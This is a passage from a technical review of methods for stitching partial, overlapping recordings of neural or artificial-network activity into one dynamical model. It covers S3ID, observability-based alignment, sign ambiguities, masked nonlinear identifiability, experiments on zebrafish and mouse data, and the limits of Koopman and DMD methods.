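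Another approach is low-rank completion, which fills in the missing entries with the values that give the matrix the lowest rank. Most of the theory behind it assumes that the missing entries are scattered at random, as Bishop and Yu point out, but here they form whole blocks. In the example, +1 and −1 both give rank 2, so minimising the rank doesn't determine which is correct. The common convex version is even worse. It minimises the sum of the singular values instead of the rank, and for a covariance matrix this equals the sum of the diagonal. That sum is 5 here for any filling between −1 and 1, so minimising it doesn't favour the true value over zero.

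A similar difficulty arises in completing the raw time series. In *Subspace Identification of Large-Scale 1D Homogeneous Networks*, Yu, Verhaegen and Hansson (2017) studied a chain of identical subsystems. They could measure only a short stretch of it, so the signals from both neighbours were unknown. They showed that low-rank completion cannot recover a signal that is missing for the whole recording. Adding rows to a matrix never lowers its rank, and rows of zeros leave it unchanged, so filling in the missing signal with zeros always minimises the rank. S3ID is also a kind of low-rank completion, but it fixes the rank at n in advance and fits all recordings and lags together.

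Aligning recordings one after another also lets errors build up. Bishop and Yu's worst-case error bound contains the factor G^(k−1), where k is the number of recordings and G is at least 4 + 12n for n latent dimensions. With ten latent dimensions and 20 recordings, this factor is at least 124^19, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Actual errors are much smaller, and in Bishop and Yu's simulations they grew in proportion to the noise. Nonnenmacher and colleagues found that aligning recordings afterwards worked very well for two recordings with plenty of data, but less well than S3ID for noisier data or 20 recordings.

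### What the lags add

In the example, one more covariance decides between the two solutions. If unit 3 has the row (a, b), the covariance between units 2 and 3 at lag 1 is 0.9a + 0.5b, which is +0.4 for the row (1, −1) and −0.4 for the row (−1, 1). Recording two contains both units and gives +0.4, so unit 3 has the row (1, −1). Its covariance with unit 1 is therefore +1, even though the two units were never recorded together.

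We no longer need the variance of unit 3, because the two equations a + b = 0 and 0.9a + 0.5b = 0.4 have a single solution. This helps in practice because private noise inflates a unit's variance, but does not inflate the covariance between units if the noise is independent between them.

The general argument is the same. Let C_J contain the rows of C for the shared units, and let M turn recording one's latent state into recording two's. Both fits must agree about the shared units at the current step and also about what to expect from them at each later step. Writing 1 and 2 for the two fits, this means

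C_J1 = C_J2 M, C_J1 A1 = C_J2 A2 M, C_J1 A1² = C_J2 A2² M

and so on up to the power n − 1. Stacking these equations gives O_J1 = O_J2 M, where O_J is the observability matrix of the shared units alone. If it has rank n, exactly one M satisfies the equation. Nonnenmacher and colleagues derive this condition, which requires the shared units, followed for enough steps, to determine the whole latent state. Each shared unit now contributes up to n rows instead of one, so a single unit can in principle align ten latent dimensions. (In the version of S3ID with free latent covariances there is no A, and the matrices C_J Π_s, stacked over the lags, take the place of O_J.)

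Engineers use the same equation without any iterative search. Döhler, Lam and Mevel (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Modal Parameters from Stochastic Subspace Identification on Multi-Setup Measurements*, describe a method for recordings that share a set of reference sensors:

1. Build a Hankel matrix for each recording and use an ordinary singular value decomposition to estimate its O.
2. Separate the rows of O for the shared sensors from the rows for the others.
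3. Multiply the other rows by the pseudoinverse of that recording's shared rows, then by the first recording's shared rows. This puts every recording in the first one's coordinates.
4. Stack all the rows and solve once for A by least squares.

This method also handles latent covariances that differ between recordings, whereas S3ID uses the same ones for every recording. Wind and traffic on a bridge change from one day to the next, and two organisations that log the same network may use quite different prompts. Suppose that in recording two of our example the second latent component has variance 4 instead of 1. The covariance between units 2 and 3 becomes −3 at lag zero and −1.1 at lag 1. If we still use the covariances from recording one, as S3ID does, solving a + b = −3 and 0.9a + 0.5b = −1.1 gives unit 3 the row (1, −4) instead of (1, −1).

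The method of Döhler and colleagues would still give (1, −1), because O depends only on A and C, which don't change with how strongly each component is excited. It therefore suits logs with different prompts better than S3ID does, as long as the prompts change only the excitation. If they also change A, which seems quite possible in a transformer, neither method is valid. Döhler and colleagues acknowledge a mild version of this problem for bridges, whose vibrations change with temperature.

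### When the shared units are not enough

Even with lags, alignment can fail if two components have the same eigenvalue. If both eigenvalues in the example are 0.9 and everything else is unchanged, the covariance between units 2 and 3 at lag s is 0.9^s × (a + b), which is zero at every lag for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Nonzero lags therefore add no information, and the covariance between units 1 and 3 could still be +1 or −1. In general, if m independent components have the same eigenvalue, at least m shared units are needed to tell them apart.

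Joining also fails if the shared units don't load on some component. Suppose the eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.5, but the shared unit is now unit 1, so recording one covers units 1 and 2 and recording two covers units 1 and 3. Unit 1 has the row (1, 0), so it doesn't load on the second component. Its covariances with unit 3 show that a = 1, but b could be +1 or −1. The unknown covariance between units 2 and 3 is 1 + b, so it could be 2 or 0. Both values fit everything in the recordings, at all lags. Recordings of the same three units could be joined when the single shared unit was unit 2.

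A component that the shared units miss matters only if units in both recordings load on it. When two parties' logs of a transformer overlap only at layer 16, the alignment would fail if both early and late layers carried a component that layer 16 did not. That seems unlikely, since later layers receive their information about the text through layer 16, though a component could be very weak there.

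Near-failures are probably more common than exact failures, and they require more data. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.88, the two candidate rows for unit 3 predict covariances with unit 2 that differ most at lag 9, where they are +0.071 and −0.071. If the fit to recording one is exact and the activity is Gaussian without private noise, then by the usual large-sample formula recording two must last about 28,000 steps for the estimated covariance to be two standard errors from zero. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, the predictions differ most at lag 3, where they are +0.604 and −0.604, and about 240 steps are enough.

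Sun's lower bound on the condition number also applies to the shared units' O_J, and when the eigenvalues are real and few units are shared, it rises steeply with the number of latent dimensions, n. One shared unit can be enough in theory, but in practice a study of a network with dozens of latent dimensions should have many more.

### Recordings with no units in common

Nonnenmacher and colleagues remark that stitching might work even with no overlap. If all the eigenvalues are distinct and both fits have found all the latent dimensions, one could pair each component in one fit with the component in the other that has the same eigenvalue.

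The pairing is sound, but it doesn't determine the covariances between the recordings. In any joint model, changing the signs of both the latent state x and C in recording two leaves the outputs the same, since (−C)(−x) = Cx. A and Π₀ also stay the same, so all the eigenvalues still match. But every covariance between a unit in recording one and a unit in recording two changes sign. The two models are identical in everything within the recordings, at every lag, so no amount of data can distinguish them by covariances.

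Often more remains unknown. Suppose recording two contains only unit 3, whose autocovariance at lag s is 0.9^s + 0.5^s. This determines both eigenvalues and the sizes of the two weights, but not their signs, so the row could be any of (±1, ±1). Unit 3's covariance with unit 1 could be 1 or −1, and with unit 2 it could be 2, 0 or −2. With ten uncorrelated components, there are 1,024 combinations of signs. For an oscillating component, which has two latent dimensions, the unknown can be an angle instead of a sign.

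Spectral recovery needs no overlap, because any recording whose units make the latent state observable is enough to determine the eigenvalues. Without overlap, the covariance between units in different recordings cannot be recovered unless something else fixes the signs, even though covariance recovery is usually considered the weakest standard of success.

The sign flip also applies to the model of Turaga and colleagues, despite their apparent counterexample. They simulated 60 neurons and split them into two recordings of 30 with no overlap. Their predictions of the correlations between the two groups had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. They argue that the first recording identifies the other neurons' joint dynamics up to an unknown change of coordinates, and that the second recording then reveals the coordinates. But reversing the sign of all the activity in the second group,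 and of all the couplings between the groups, leaves each group's own statistics unchanged.

Their simulation, however, included a measured stimulus that both recordings share. A model with the wrong sign would predict that the second group responds to the stimulus in the opposite direction, so the data can rule it out. The stimulus in effect serves as the overlap, even though it accounted for only about 2 percent of the neurons' variance. But it may not be a dependable substitute for shared neurons. When Turaga and colleagues hid parts of real recordings from mouse cortex, they could not get good results without shared neurons and concluded that some overlap was critical.

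Language model logs usually contain something comparable, since both parties know their tokens. A variable that equals 1 whenever the token is a comma is available in both logs, even if the prompts differ and no units overlap. Its covariances with the units could fix the sign of any component that responds to commas. If a latent state has a skewed distribution, the skew could also fix its sign, because flipping the sign reverses the skew. S3ID uses only covariances, so it could not detect this reversal.

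### Recordings with different masks in nonlinear models

A recent theorem extends part of this to nonlinear systems. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) consider models in which x(t+1) = g(x(t)) plus Gaussian noise, and y(t) is a noisy measurement of f(x(t)). Both g and f can be nonlinear. They prove that, with complete recordings, any two such models that produce the same data distribution have latent states related by x → Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The main requirements are that f is smooth and never maps two different latent states to the same output, and that the Jacobian of g is invertible at some point. The latent coordinates are then about as arbitrary as in a linear model, apart from the added constant.

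The result still holds when different recordings hide different outputs behind a mask, provided two further conditions are met. The outputs visible under each mask must determine the latent state, with a smooth inverse. For any two masks, the outputs visible under both must also determine it.

The proof resembles the alignment of linear fits. For each mask, the original theorem gives a map x → Mx + c between the two models. The maps for two masks must describe the same activity in the shared outputs, so they must be identical if those outputs determine the latent state. Because this argument compares two masks at a time, a chain in which each mask overlaps sufficiently with the next should be enough, although the theorem requires sufficient overlap between every pair.

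The condition on shared outputs is much stricter than the one for linear models with lags. It must hold at a single step, so in the linear case C_J must have rank n, which takes at least n shared units, the same overlap that Bishop and Yu need without lags. In the three-unit example, one shared unit can't determine two latent numbers at a single step, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the lag-1 covariance is enough to join the recordings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a weaker one that uses several steps of the shared units might also exist for nonlinear models.

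Tolle and colleagues needed the theorem for a much milder problem than stitching. They had recordings from 99 electrodes in a patient's brain. For each pulse of current, they hid the two electrodes nearest the stimulation site, because the pulse distorts the signal there. Any two sets of visible electrodes therefore share at least 95, and the model has 25 latent dimensions. They consider it unlikely that the hidden electrodes carry information missing from all the others, which is reasonable for four electrodes out of 99 but would not be for half of a network.

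The theorem also requires the choice of mask to be independent of the latent state. Logs split by layer between two organisations can meet this requirement. A mixture-of-experts network does not, because its router uses the hidden vector to select which experts to run.

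## Experiments that hide part of a known recording

The conditions for joining recordings assume exact covariances, but real recordings are short and noisy. Measuring how well stitching works in practice requires knowing the true values of what it predicts, so the usual experiment hides part of a complete recording, fits a model to the rest and compares the model's predictions with the hidden part. Nonnenmacher and colleagues did this for S3ID with a simulated linear system, a simulated network of spiking neurons and a recording of a zebrafish brain.

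### A simulated linear system

The easiest test used data that satisfy all of the method's assumptions. Nonnenmacher and colleagues simulated a linear dynamical system with 1,000 units and ten latent dimensions, in which private noise made up half of each unit's variance. The eigenvalues had absolute values between 0.9 and 0.99, so the time constants ran from about 9.5 to 99 steps. Each of two overlapping groups of units was visible for 50,000 steps, for a total of 100,000. They varied the overlap from 1 to 100 percent of the units and used 20 simulated data sets.

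At 5 percent overlap, or 50 shared units, S3ID's predictions of the lag-zero covariances between units in different recordings had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. EM also worked well at small overlaps, but its results became more variable as the overlap shrank, even though each fit was the best of four random starts. A third method, GROUSE, tracks a low-dimensional subspace through data with missing entries. It found the right subspace when the overlap was at least 30 percent and failed below that.

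GROUSE's failure doesn't show that small overlaps are inherently difficult. A 30% overlap is 300 shared units, while the condition Bishop and Yu proved for lag-zero covariances requires only ten. GROUSE is designed for entries missing at random, not in whole blocks. Factor analysis models lag-zero covariances with a few shared factors plus private noise, so aligning separate factor analysis fits also ignores the lags, but this approach did very well on the same example.

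The smallest overlap in this experiment was 1 percent, or ten units, which equals the number of latent dimensions. Lag-zero covariances were therefore always enough, in principle, to join the recordings, so the simulation did not test whether covariances at nonzero lags make it possible to join recordings that share fewer units than there are latent dimensions.

It is hard to say how much of S3ID's advantage over separate fits with 20 recordings comes from joint fitting, because S3ID also uses the lags and factor analysis does not. A fairer comparison would have been with the engineers' method of aligning observability matrices, but the paper doesn't include it.

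One of the reviewers of the paper by Nonnenmacher and colleagues asked how to choose n and what happens if the choice is wrong. The published version answers both questions for the case of 5 percent overlap:

| Latent dimensions in the fitted model | Correlation of predicted with true covariances |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 10 (correct) | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

Setting n too low is much more harmful than setting it too high. A model with too few dimensions leaves out part of what the units share, but any extra dimensions can be given little weight. With n set to 20 or 50, the eigenvalues of the estimated Π₀ and A showed a bend at the tenth value, so the correct n could be read off afterwards. Nonnenmacher and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a larger n than expected.

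Another simulation tested S3ID as a starting point for EM, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 units, 10 percent overlap and 15,000 steps per recording. S3ID made one pass over the data, and then EM ran for at most 50 iterations. The combination found the latent subspace more accurately than S3ID alone and more reliably than EM from a random start. It took no longer overall than EM alone, because the better start made EM converge faster. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of units, and 50 iterations of EM took about an hour and a half for 100,000 units.

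These results meet the standard of covariance recovery, except that they don't show whether the predictions have the right scale. The correlation coefficient would still be 1 if every prediction were half its true size. The simulation could also have tested spectral recovery, because the true eigenvalues were known, but the paper uses the estimated eigenvalues only to choose n and does not quantify their error.

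### A simulated network of spiking neurons

The next test violated the assumption of linearity. Nonnenmacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory spiking neurons for 60,000 steps. The excitatory neurons formed ten clusters, with a connection probability of 30 percent within a cluster and 10 percent between clusters. This clustering produced smooth oscillations shared by whole clusters. Two recordings of the excitatory neurons overlapped by 10 percent, and each contained neurons from every cluster.

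A linear model with 20 latent dimensions, fitted by S3ID and refined by EM, recovered the covariances between the recordings well at lag zero but poorly at long lags. The version of S3ID that fits a free latent covariance matrix for each lag did much better at the long lags.

The linear model's poor predictions at long lags suggest that its eigenvalues don't describe how the network's activity decays and oscillates. A test at lag zero would not have revealed this. The free version has no eigenvalues to check, so it succeeded only at recovering covariances over the 40 lags in the fit.

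The free version did recover the network's clusters. Neurons in the same cluster should depend on the latent state in similar ways, so Nonnenmacher and colleagues grouped the rows of C with a standard clustering algorithm. This put every neuron in the correct cluster when C came from the free version, and most neurons when it came from the linear model. Since every cluster was spread over both recordings, the grouping could work only if the recordings were properly aligned.

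A reviewer asked how sensitive the method is to recording some clusters less thoroughly than others, and the published paper reports a test in which the recordings included only some of the neurons in two of the ten clusters. For neurons in those two clusters, the correlation between predicted and true lag-zero covariances was 0.97 with half of the neurons sampled, 0.80 with 40 percent and 0.32 with 30 percent. The clustering was still perfect at 40 percent, but below that the two clusters merged into one.

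Throughout this decline, the correlation over all clusters stayed above 0.97. An average over the whole network can therefore be high even when the predictions for a fifth of its clusters are nearly useless. Anyone who stitches logs of a mixture-of-experts network should probably check rarely used experts separately, because their units have the least data.

### A zebrafish brain divided in two

The largest test used a real recording of a larval zebrafish. A microscope had scanned the fish's whole brain in 41 horizontal planes, 1.15 times per second, for 1,200 time points (about 17 minutes). Nonnenmacher and colleagues removed the background and treated each of the remaining 7,828,017 voxels, or small volumes of tissue, as a unit. They then pretended that the microscope had recorded planes 1 to 21 in one session and planes 21 to 41 in another, so the two sessions shared only plane 21. The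 model had ten latent dimensions.

They tested the predictions on a million random pairs of voxels that the pretend sessions never covered together. According to a reviewer's reading of the submitted manuscript, the free version of S3ID reached a correlation of about 0.9 at lag zero. The same reviewer pointed out that this number is hard to interpret without a simpler method for comparison. In the published paper, factor analysis on each session followed by alignment reached 0.71, and GROUSE reached 0.72. S3ID is clearly better, but even methods that ignore the lags predict fairly well.

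Nonnenmacher and colleagues also report that the free version did better on the divided data than the linear version did on the complete data. If so, assuming linear dynamics hurt performance more than losing the joint recordings did. But their figure caption describes the complete-data model as free too, so it is unclear which models they compared.

This experiment is an impressive demonstration of scale but a weak test of small overlaps. The two halves share only one of the 41 planes, but that plane, plane 21, contains 234,572 voxels, more than 23,000 for every latent dimension in the model. A reviewer of the paper by Nonnenmacher and colleagues raised this point and asked whether lagged covariances add much in such a case. They are probably not needed to align the two halves. S3ID may outperform the other methods because it fits both halves together, or because it uses the lags to separate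 signal from noise.

The division was also artificial, because both halves came from one fish during the same 17 minutes. The latent state therefore varied by similar amounts in each, as S3ID assumes. Two real sessions could differ in the animal's behavior, the noise in the signal and the exact position of the tissue. There is also a limit to how high the scores can go, because the "true" covariances are estimates from 1,200 frames. Two unrelated voxels would typically show a correlation of about 0.03 by chance, and more if their activity changes slowly.

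Only covariance recovery can be tested with such data, since nobody knows the true eigenvalues of a zebrafish brain.

### Recordings from separate sessions

Stitching truly separate sessions is harder. *CalM* (2026), which presents a large model of neural activity, notes that most methods for latent dynamics are still trained on one session at a time and cannot directly handle different sets of neurons. Sessions from different animals usually have no neurons in common, so a method has to link them in some other way. *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* (2026), for example, pools neurons with similar properties instead of matching individual cells.

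LFADS, an important nonlinear method, is a neural network that learns latent dynamics from recorded spikes. Its multi-session version shares those dynamics across sessions but gives each session its own maps to and from the latent state. Dabagia and colleagues explain that it sets up these maps by matching responses averaged over repeated trials, so it relies on the task. If two animals reach to the left, their average activity during that reach provides a common reference. Standard prompts could provide a similar reference for two logs of a language model.

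Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, compared LFADS with their own method, NeuroPaint, on sessions that were actually recorded separately. NeuroPaint is a transformer trained to reconstruct the activity of whole brain areas that are hidden from it at random. It learns about each area from the sessions that include it. One data set had 20 sessions from 20 mice, with three to seven of eight chosen areas recorded in each session. The other had 40 sessions from 16 mice, with four to six of eight areas recorded in each. In every session, the researchers kept one recorded area out of training for the test.

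The score was the fraction of deviance explained, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting each neuron's average firing rate, and negative for anything worse. On the 40 sessions, NeuroPaint scored 0.10 and LFADS 0.08. Leaving out the worst 5 percent of neurons raised these to 0.12 and 0.10. These scores are low, though Xia and colleagues describe NeuroPaint's lead as large. They argue that low scores are unavoidable because real neurons fire rarely and irregularly. This is plausible, but they can't calculate the highest possible score without the true firing rates.

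Simple regression from the recorded neurons to the hidden ones failed. On the 40 sessions, 63 percent of neurons had negative scores, and a few predictions were so extreme that the average score was about −5 × 10²³. Larger versions of LFADS had similar trouble. A linear version of NeuroPaint, which predicts each time step from a window of three time bins and has no model of dynamics, did about as well as ordinary LFADS. This suggests that in this test, sharing a map between areas across sessions mattered more than modelling how activity evolves.

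The test was also easier than the one for S3ID in one important respect, because it used trials in which the hidden neurons and the other areas were recorded together. Xia and colleagues fitted a regression from the inferred latent factors to the hidden neurons on 60 percent of the test trials, then scored it on the other 40 percent. The result shows that the factors contain some information about the hidden area. This is a weaker result than covariance recovery, which requires the model to predict covariances without any joint data.

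Xia and colleagues also decoded the mouse's choice from the factors inferred for the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain whose recording was hidden. Accuracy was 70 percent, compared with 52 percent from the area's actual spikes and 33 percent by chance. They take this as a sign that the factors are a cleaner and more complete picture of the area. But the factors are computed from other areas, so the higher accuracy may partly reflect information about the choice in those areas.

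Separate sessions may also follow different dynamics. In *Meta-Dynamical State Space Models for Integrative Neural Data Analysis*, Vermani, Nassar and colleagues (2024) simulated recordings whose latent states went round the same loop at different speeds. They fitted one shared model of the dynamics, with a separate map from the latent state to each recording. With two recordings, the model either learned two unrelated solutions or overfitted one recording. With 20, it learned the loop but not the different speeds, so its forecasts were poor.

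In a linear model, the speed of an oscillation is the angle of a complex eigenvalue. Stitching with a single A would therefore get the spectrum wrong for most of these recordings, however much data was available. Vermani and colleagues instead give each recording a short vector that adjusts the shared dynamics. In the simulation, a single number per recording was enough for good forecasts 50 steps ahead, and that number closely tracked the speed. Tracking the speed comes close to recovering the spectrum, at least for one simple kind of variation. They also applied the method to recordings of motor cortex during different reaching tasks, where the true dynamics are unknown.

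The worm *C. elegans* offers a closer parallel to an artificial network, because researchers can identify the same neuron in different animals. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* describes a model built from about 100 neurons. Its predictions were still highly accurate when tested on other worms, some of which shared as few as eight neurons with the model. A single neuron could be enough to build a meaningful model, but only some neurons worked, which fits the observability condition. Predicting future movements also requires roughly correct time scales, so the test measures more than covariances at lag zero.

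### Good predictions from the wrong dynamics

A model can predict held-out neurons well even when its latent dynamics differ from the true ones. Dabholkar and Barak (2024) show this in *When predict can also explain*. They trained 400 models with 4 to 15 states on data from a simple system that cycles through four hidden states. All of the models predicted held-out neurons well, and the true states could be decoded from any of them, but many models also had extra states and transitions that the real system lacks. A model's prediction score was barely related to how much of this spurious structure it had.

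The table of results for S3ID shows the same thing. Models with 20 or 50 latent dimensions predicted the hidden covariances almost as well as the correct model with ten, so this score alone would hardly distinguish them. Choosing a generous n is good advice for recovering covariances, but recovering the spectrum also requires deciding which of the extra eigenvalues are genuine.

Dabholkar and Barak propose an additional test, which freezes the model and uses only a few trials to learn to predict a new group of neurons from its latent state. If the model has redundant states, those few trials must determine how more states relate to the new neurons, so each relationship is estimated less accurately. Among models with nearly perfect ordinary scores, those that predicted the new neurons better after six trials tended to have less spurious structure. This test would be easy to run on a stitched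 model of an artificial network, as long as some units were kept back for it.

Another approach is to estimate the connections between neurons directly. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, averages lag-zero and lag-one covariances over sessions that each cover some of the neurons, then multiplies the lag-one matrix by the inverse of the lag-zero matrix to estimate the full weight matrix. This requires every pair of neurons to appear together in at least one session. If each session covers four of 12 neurons, chosen at random, a given pair appears together in one session in eleven on average.

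In simulated networks of 12 neurons, the error in the estimated weights was 0.094 when every session covered all the neurons and 0.307 when each session covered a third of them. Guessing gave an error of about 0.54. At one third coverage, the error was 0.592, worse than guessing, before Simeon imposed constraints such as non-negative weights and no connections from a neuron to itself. Without random stimulation, the estimate failed badly even when sessions covered most or all of the neurons, because the network's own activity did not excite every direction. Recovering the weights would be a large step towards mechanism recovery, but these networks are tiny and were designed to satisfy the constraints.

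The most direct test of mechanism recovery is to disturb the system and see whether the model predicts what happens. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used two simulated circuits of 500 spiking neurons, each divided into areas A and B. B sent signals back to A in only one of them, but the circuits behaved almost identically when left alone. The researchers then trained artificial networks to reproduce recordings of all 500 neurons, and switched area B on or off in both the circuits and the trained networks.

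A standard recurrent network matched the undisturbed activity slightly better than one with biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. But it was far worse at predicting the effect of the disturbance. Its prediction of how often area A would respond was wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained network. The recordings of the simulated circuits were complete, so perfect stitching would not have prevented the standard network's errors. Similar constraints also improved predictions for real mice.

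A linear model can pass this kind of test if it is given the right additional information. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a linear dynamical system that allows connections only where the worm's known wiring diagram has them. The researchers fitted it to recordings in which they stimulated neurons with light, then used it to predict responses to stimulation in other worms. Its predictions reached 92 percent of the maximum accuracy possible given how reproducible the responses were. Models with an equally sparse but shuffled wiring diagram did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the real diagram did not help.

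Of these experiments, this one comes closest to recovering the mechanism of a real nervous system, although it tests responses to interventions and not fixed points. It depended on a wiring diagram and on data from deliberate stimulation. The owner of an artificial network, who knows the weights and can overwrite any unit, has the equivalent of both, but an outside party with only partial logs has neither.

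## What lagged covariances miss when the dynamics are nonlinear

A variable that is always either +1 or −1 and changes sign with probability 0.05 at each step has autocovariance 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 at lag 1 and 0.9^s at lag s. A latent component that follows x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), where w is Gaussian noise with variance 0.19, has the same autocovariance at every lag. Any method that uses only covariances must therefore return the same model for both, with one component that decays towards zero with a time constant of 9.5 steps. This model is right for the Gaussian component, but the two-valued variable has two stable states, stays in each for 20 steps on average, and is never at zero, the model's only fixed point.

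The model meets the weaker standards. It recovers the covariance at every lag, and its eigenvalue is meaningful because the matrix of switching probabilities, with rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9. But it fails completely to recover the mechanism. In the spiking-network test of S3ID, poor predictions at long lags revealed that the linear model was wrong, whereas here there is no error at any lag.

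The two systems are easy to tell apart from the raw data. The square of the switching variable is always 1, while the square of the Gaussian component varies, with autocovariance 2 × 0.81^s. The linear model's errors also differ between the systems. For the switching variable, they have size 0.1 when the sign stays the same and 1.9 when it changes. The larger errors occur once in 20 steps, whereas Gaussian errors with the same variance would be that large less than once in 50,000 steps. This check takes little compute and is worth running on any stitched model. It becomes less sensitive when each unit mixes many switches, because the sum of 20 independent switches looks close to Gaussian.

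### Koopman theory and delayed measurements

The main reply to this objection is that a nonlinear system becomes linear if we follow enough functions of its state. This idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman in 1931. Suppose a system moves from state x to F(x) in one step. An observable is any function g that assigns a number to each state, such as one unit's activation. The Koopman operator K, as Colbrook (2023) defines it in *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms*, turns g into the function that gives its value one step later:

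(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even when F is not, because the later value of a sum of functions is the sum of their later values. But K acts on functions, and the space of functions usually has infinitely many dimensions.

Sometimes adding a few functions of the state is enough to make a nonlinear system linear. Let x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) and z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + x(t)². Since x² is multiplied by 0.81 at every step, we can add q = x² as a third variable and get z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + q(t) and q(t+1) = 0.81 q(t). The three variables then form an exact linear system with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Such a set of functions spans an invariant subspace, meaning that K maps every function in the subspace to another function in it. In most nonlinear systems, each added function requires another.

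Delayed measurements provide candidate functions, so we don't have to guess them. If a unit's activation is f(x), its activation one step later is (Kf)(x), and two steps later it is (K²f)(x). A Hankel matrix of raw activations therefore contains samples of f, Kf, K²f and so on. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits the matrix that best maps each snapshot of data to the next, and Hankel-DMD applies DMD to the Hankel matrix. Researchers have since applied DMD to transformers.

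Arbabi and Mezić (2016), in *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties*, prove when this works. The system must be deterministic and ergodic, meaning averages over one long trajectory equal averages over the whole attractor (the set of states where the system ends up). The measured function must lie in an invariant subspace of finite dimension k. As the recording gets longer, the eigenvalues from k + 1 delayed columns then converge to true eigenvalues of K. They extend the result to trajectories that start outside the attractor and approach it.

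On an attractor, K preserves the mean square of every function, so all its eigenvalues have absolute value 1. The convergence guarantee therefore covers lasting oscillations but not time constants of decay. It also gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to determine how long a recording must be.

Delays don't solve the problem of the switching variable either. In the proof, the fitted coefficients depend on the data only through averages of products f(t) f(t+s), which are lagged covariances when the mean is zero. Hankel-DMD therefore gives the eigenvalue 0.9 for both of our systems. Arbabi and Mezić note that DMD on a Hankel matrix recovers the same linear system as the eigensystem realization algorithm, a standard form of subspace identification. Koopman theory changes how we interpret the result, but the calculation still uses the same information.

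To use more information, we have to add nonlinear functions of the measurements, as extended DMD does. Including squares would add a mode at 0.81 for the Gaussian component but not for the switching variable. But a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, and with partial recordings we can't compute the product of two units unless some recording includes both. It is probably more practical to stitch the recordings first and then use the squares and pairwise products of the estimated latent variables, since ten latent variables have only 55. This works only if each recording determines the latent state well.

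### What a finite linear model leaves out

A nonlinear readout can also make a simple system look complicated. Suppose the latent state is the Gaussian component with eigenvalue 0.9, and a unit's activation equals that state when it is positive and zero otherwise. Many artificial networks use this rule, called a rectified linear unit. Expanding the readout in polynomials shows that about 73 percent of the unit's variance decays with eigenvalue 0.9 and 23 percent with 0.81. The rest is spread over infinitely many higher even powers, starting with 0.9⁴ and 0.9⁶. The Hankel matrix therefore has infinite rank, even though the latent state is one number.

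A one-dimensional fit to the first two lags would give an eigenvalue of about 0.87 and a time constant of 7.4 steps instead of 9.5. A higher-dimensional fit can separate 0.9 from 0.81, but this takes a lot of data because the two are close together. Even a perfect fit would list them as separate components, so someone reading the spectrum could easily mistake one mechanism for several.

Chaotic systems may have no spectrum of this kind. The standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz used as a simple model of convection. Its trajectory circles one of two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other. Arbabi and Mezić explain that the only eigenvalue of K on this attractor is 1, with constant functions as its eigenfunctions. Every additional delay adds a dimension, so no finite linear system describes how the measurements evolve. An algorithm will still return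 eigenvalues for any n we choose, but K has no eigenvalues other than 1 for them to approach.

In *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System*, Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016) deal with this by replacing a self-contained linear model with one driven by an outside input. Their method, HAVOK, decomposes a Hankel matrix of one variable, fits a linear model to all but the last of the retained coordinates, and treats the last as the input. For the Lorenz system they kept 15 coordinates, so the fifteenth drives a linear model of the other 14. The input is nearly zero most of the time, with bursts that start almost one full circuit before the trajectory changes lobes, although the method occasionally misses a change.

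Fitted to 50 time units of data, the model followed the main lobe changes over the next 50, with errors that slowly grew. But it needs the recorded fifteenth coordinate as input throughout, so it can't forecast on its own. Its eigenvalues show that without this input it would oscillate with almost no growth or decay. *Structured Time-Delay Models for Dynamical Systems with Connections to Frenet-Serret Frame* (2021) reports that the linear model alone reconstructs general nonlinear systems poorly. HAVOK is useful for detecting when a linear description breaks down, but the information about the lobe changes is in the input, which the model doesn't explain.

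### Systems with several fixed points

A linear system has either one isolated fixed point or a whole line or plane of them. However, some nonlinear systems with several isolated fixed points are exactly linear in suitable coordinates. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) constructs smooth examples in two or more dimensions with any finite number of such points. Brunton and colleagues' conclusion that a system with more than one fixed point has no finite-dimensional invariant subspace that includes the state itself is therefore false in general, as is the statement in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) that no linear model can capture several fixed points.

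Their construction starts from a three-dimensional linear system with a line of fixed points. They bend a two-dimensional surface so that it follows the flow but crosses the line at only two points. Motion on the surface is then a nonlinear planar system with two fixed points. They need a 20-dimensional linear system to include the original state among the coordinates.

The counterexample doesn't help with the switching problem, though. Both of its fixed points are saddles, which attract trajectories along some directions and repel them along others, and some trajectories go off to infinity. Arathoon and Kvalheim point out that a system still can't have an exact linear embedding if it has two stable fixed points or trajectories that run from one fixed point to another.

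In *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) prove a theorem that covers most cases of interest. A limit set is whatever a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a fixed point or a repeating cycle. The theorem applies to a connected region in which every trajectory stays bounded and there are at most countably many limit sets. Any continuous map from this region to a finite-dimensional linear system must send all the limit sets to the same place, so the map cannot be one-to-one if there is more than one limit set.

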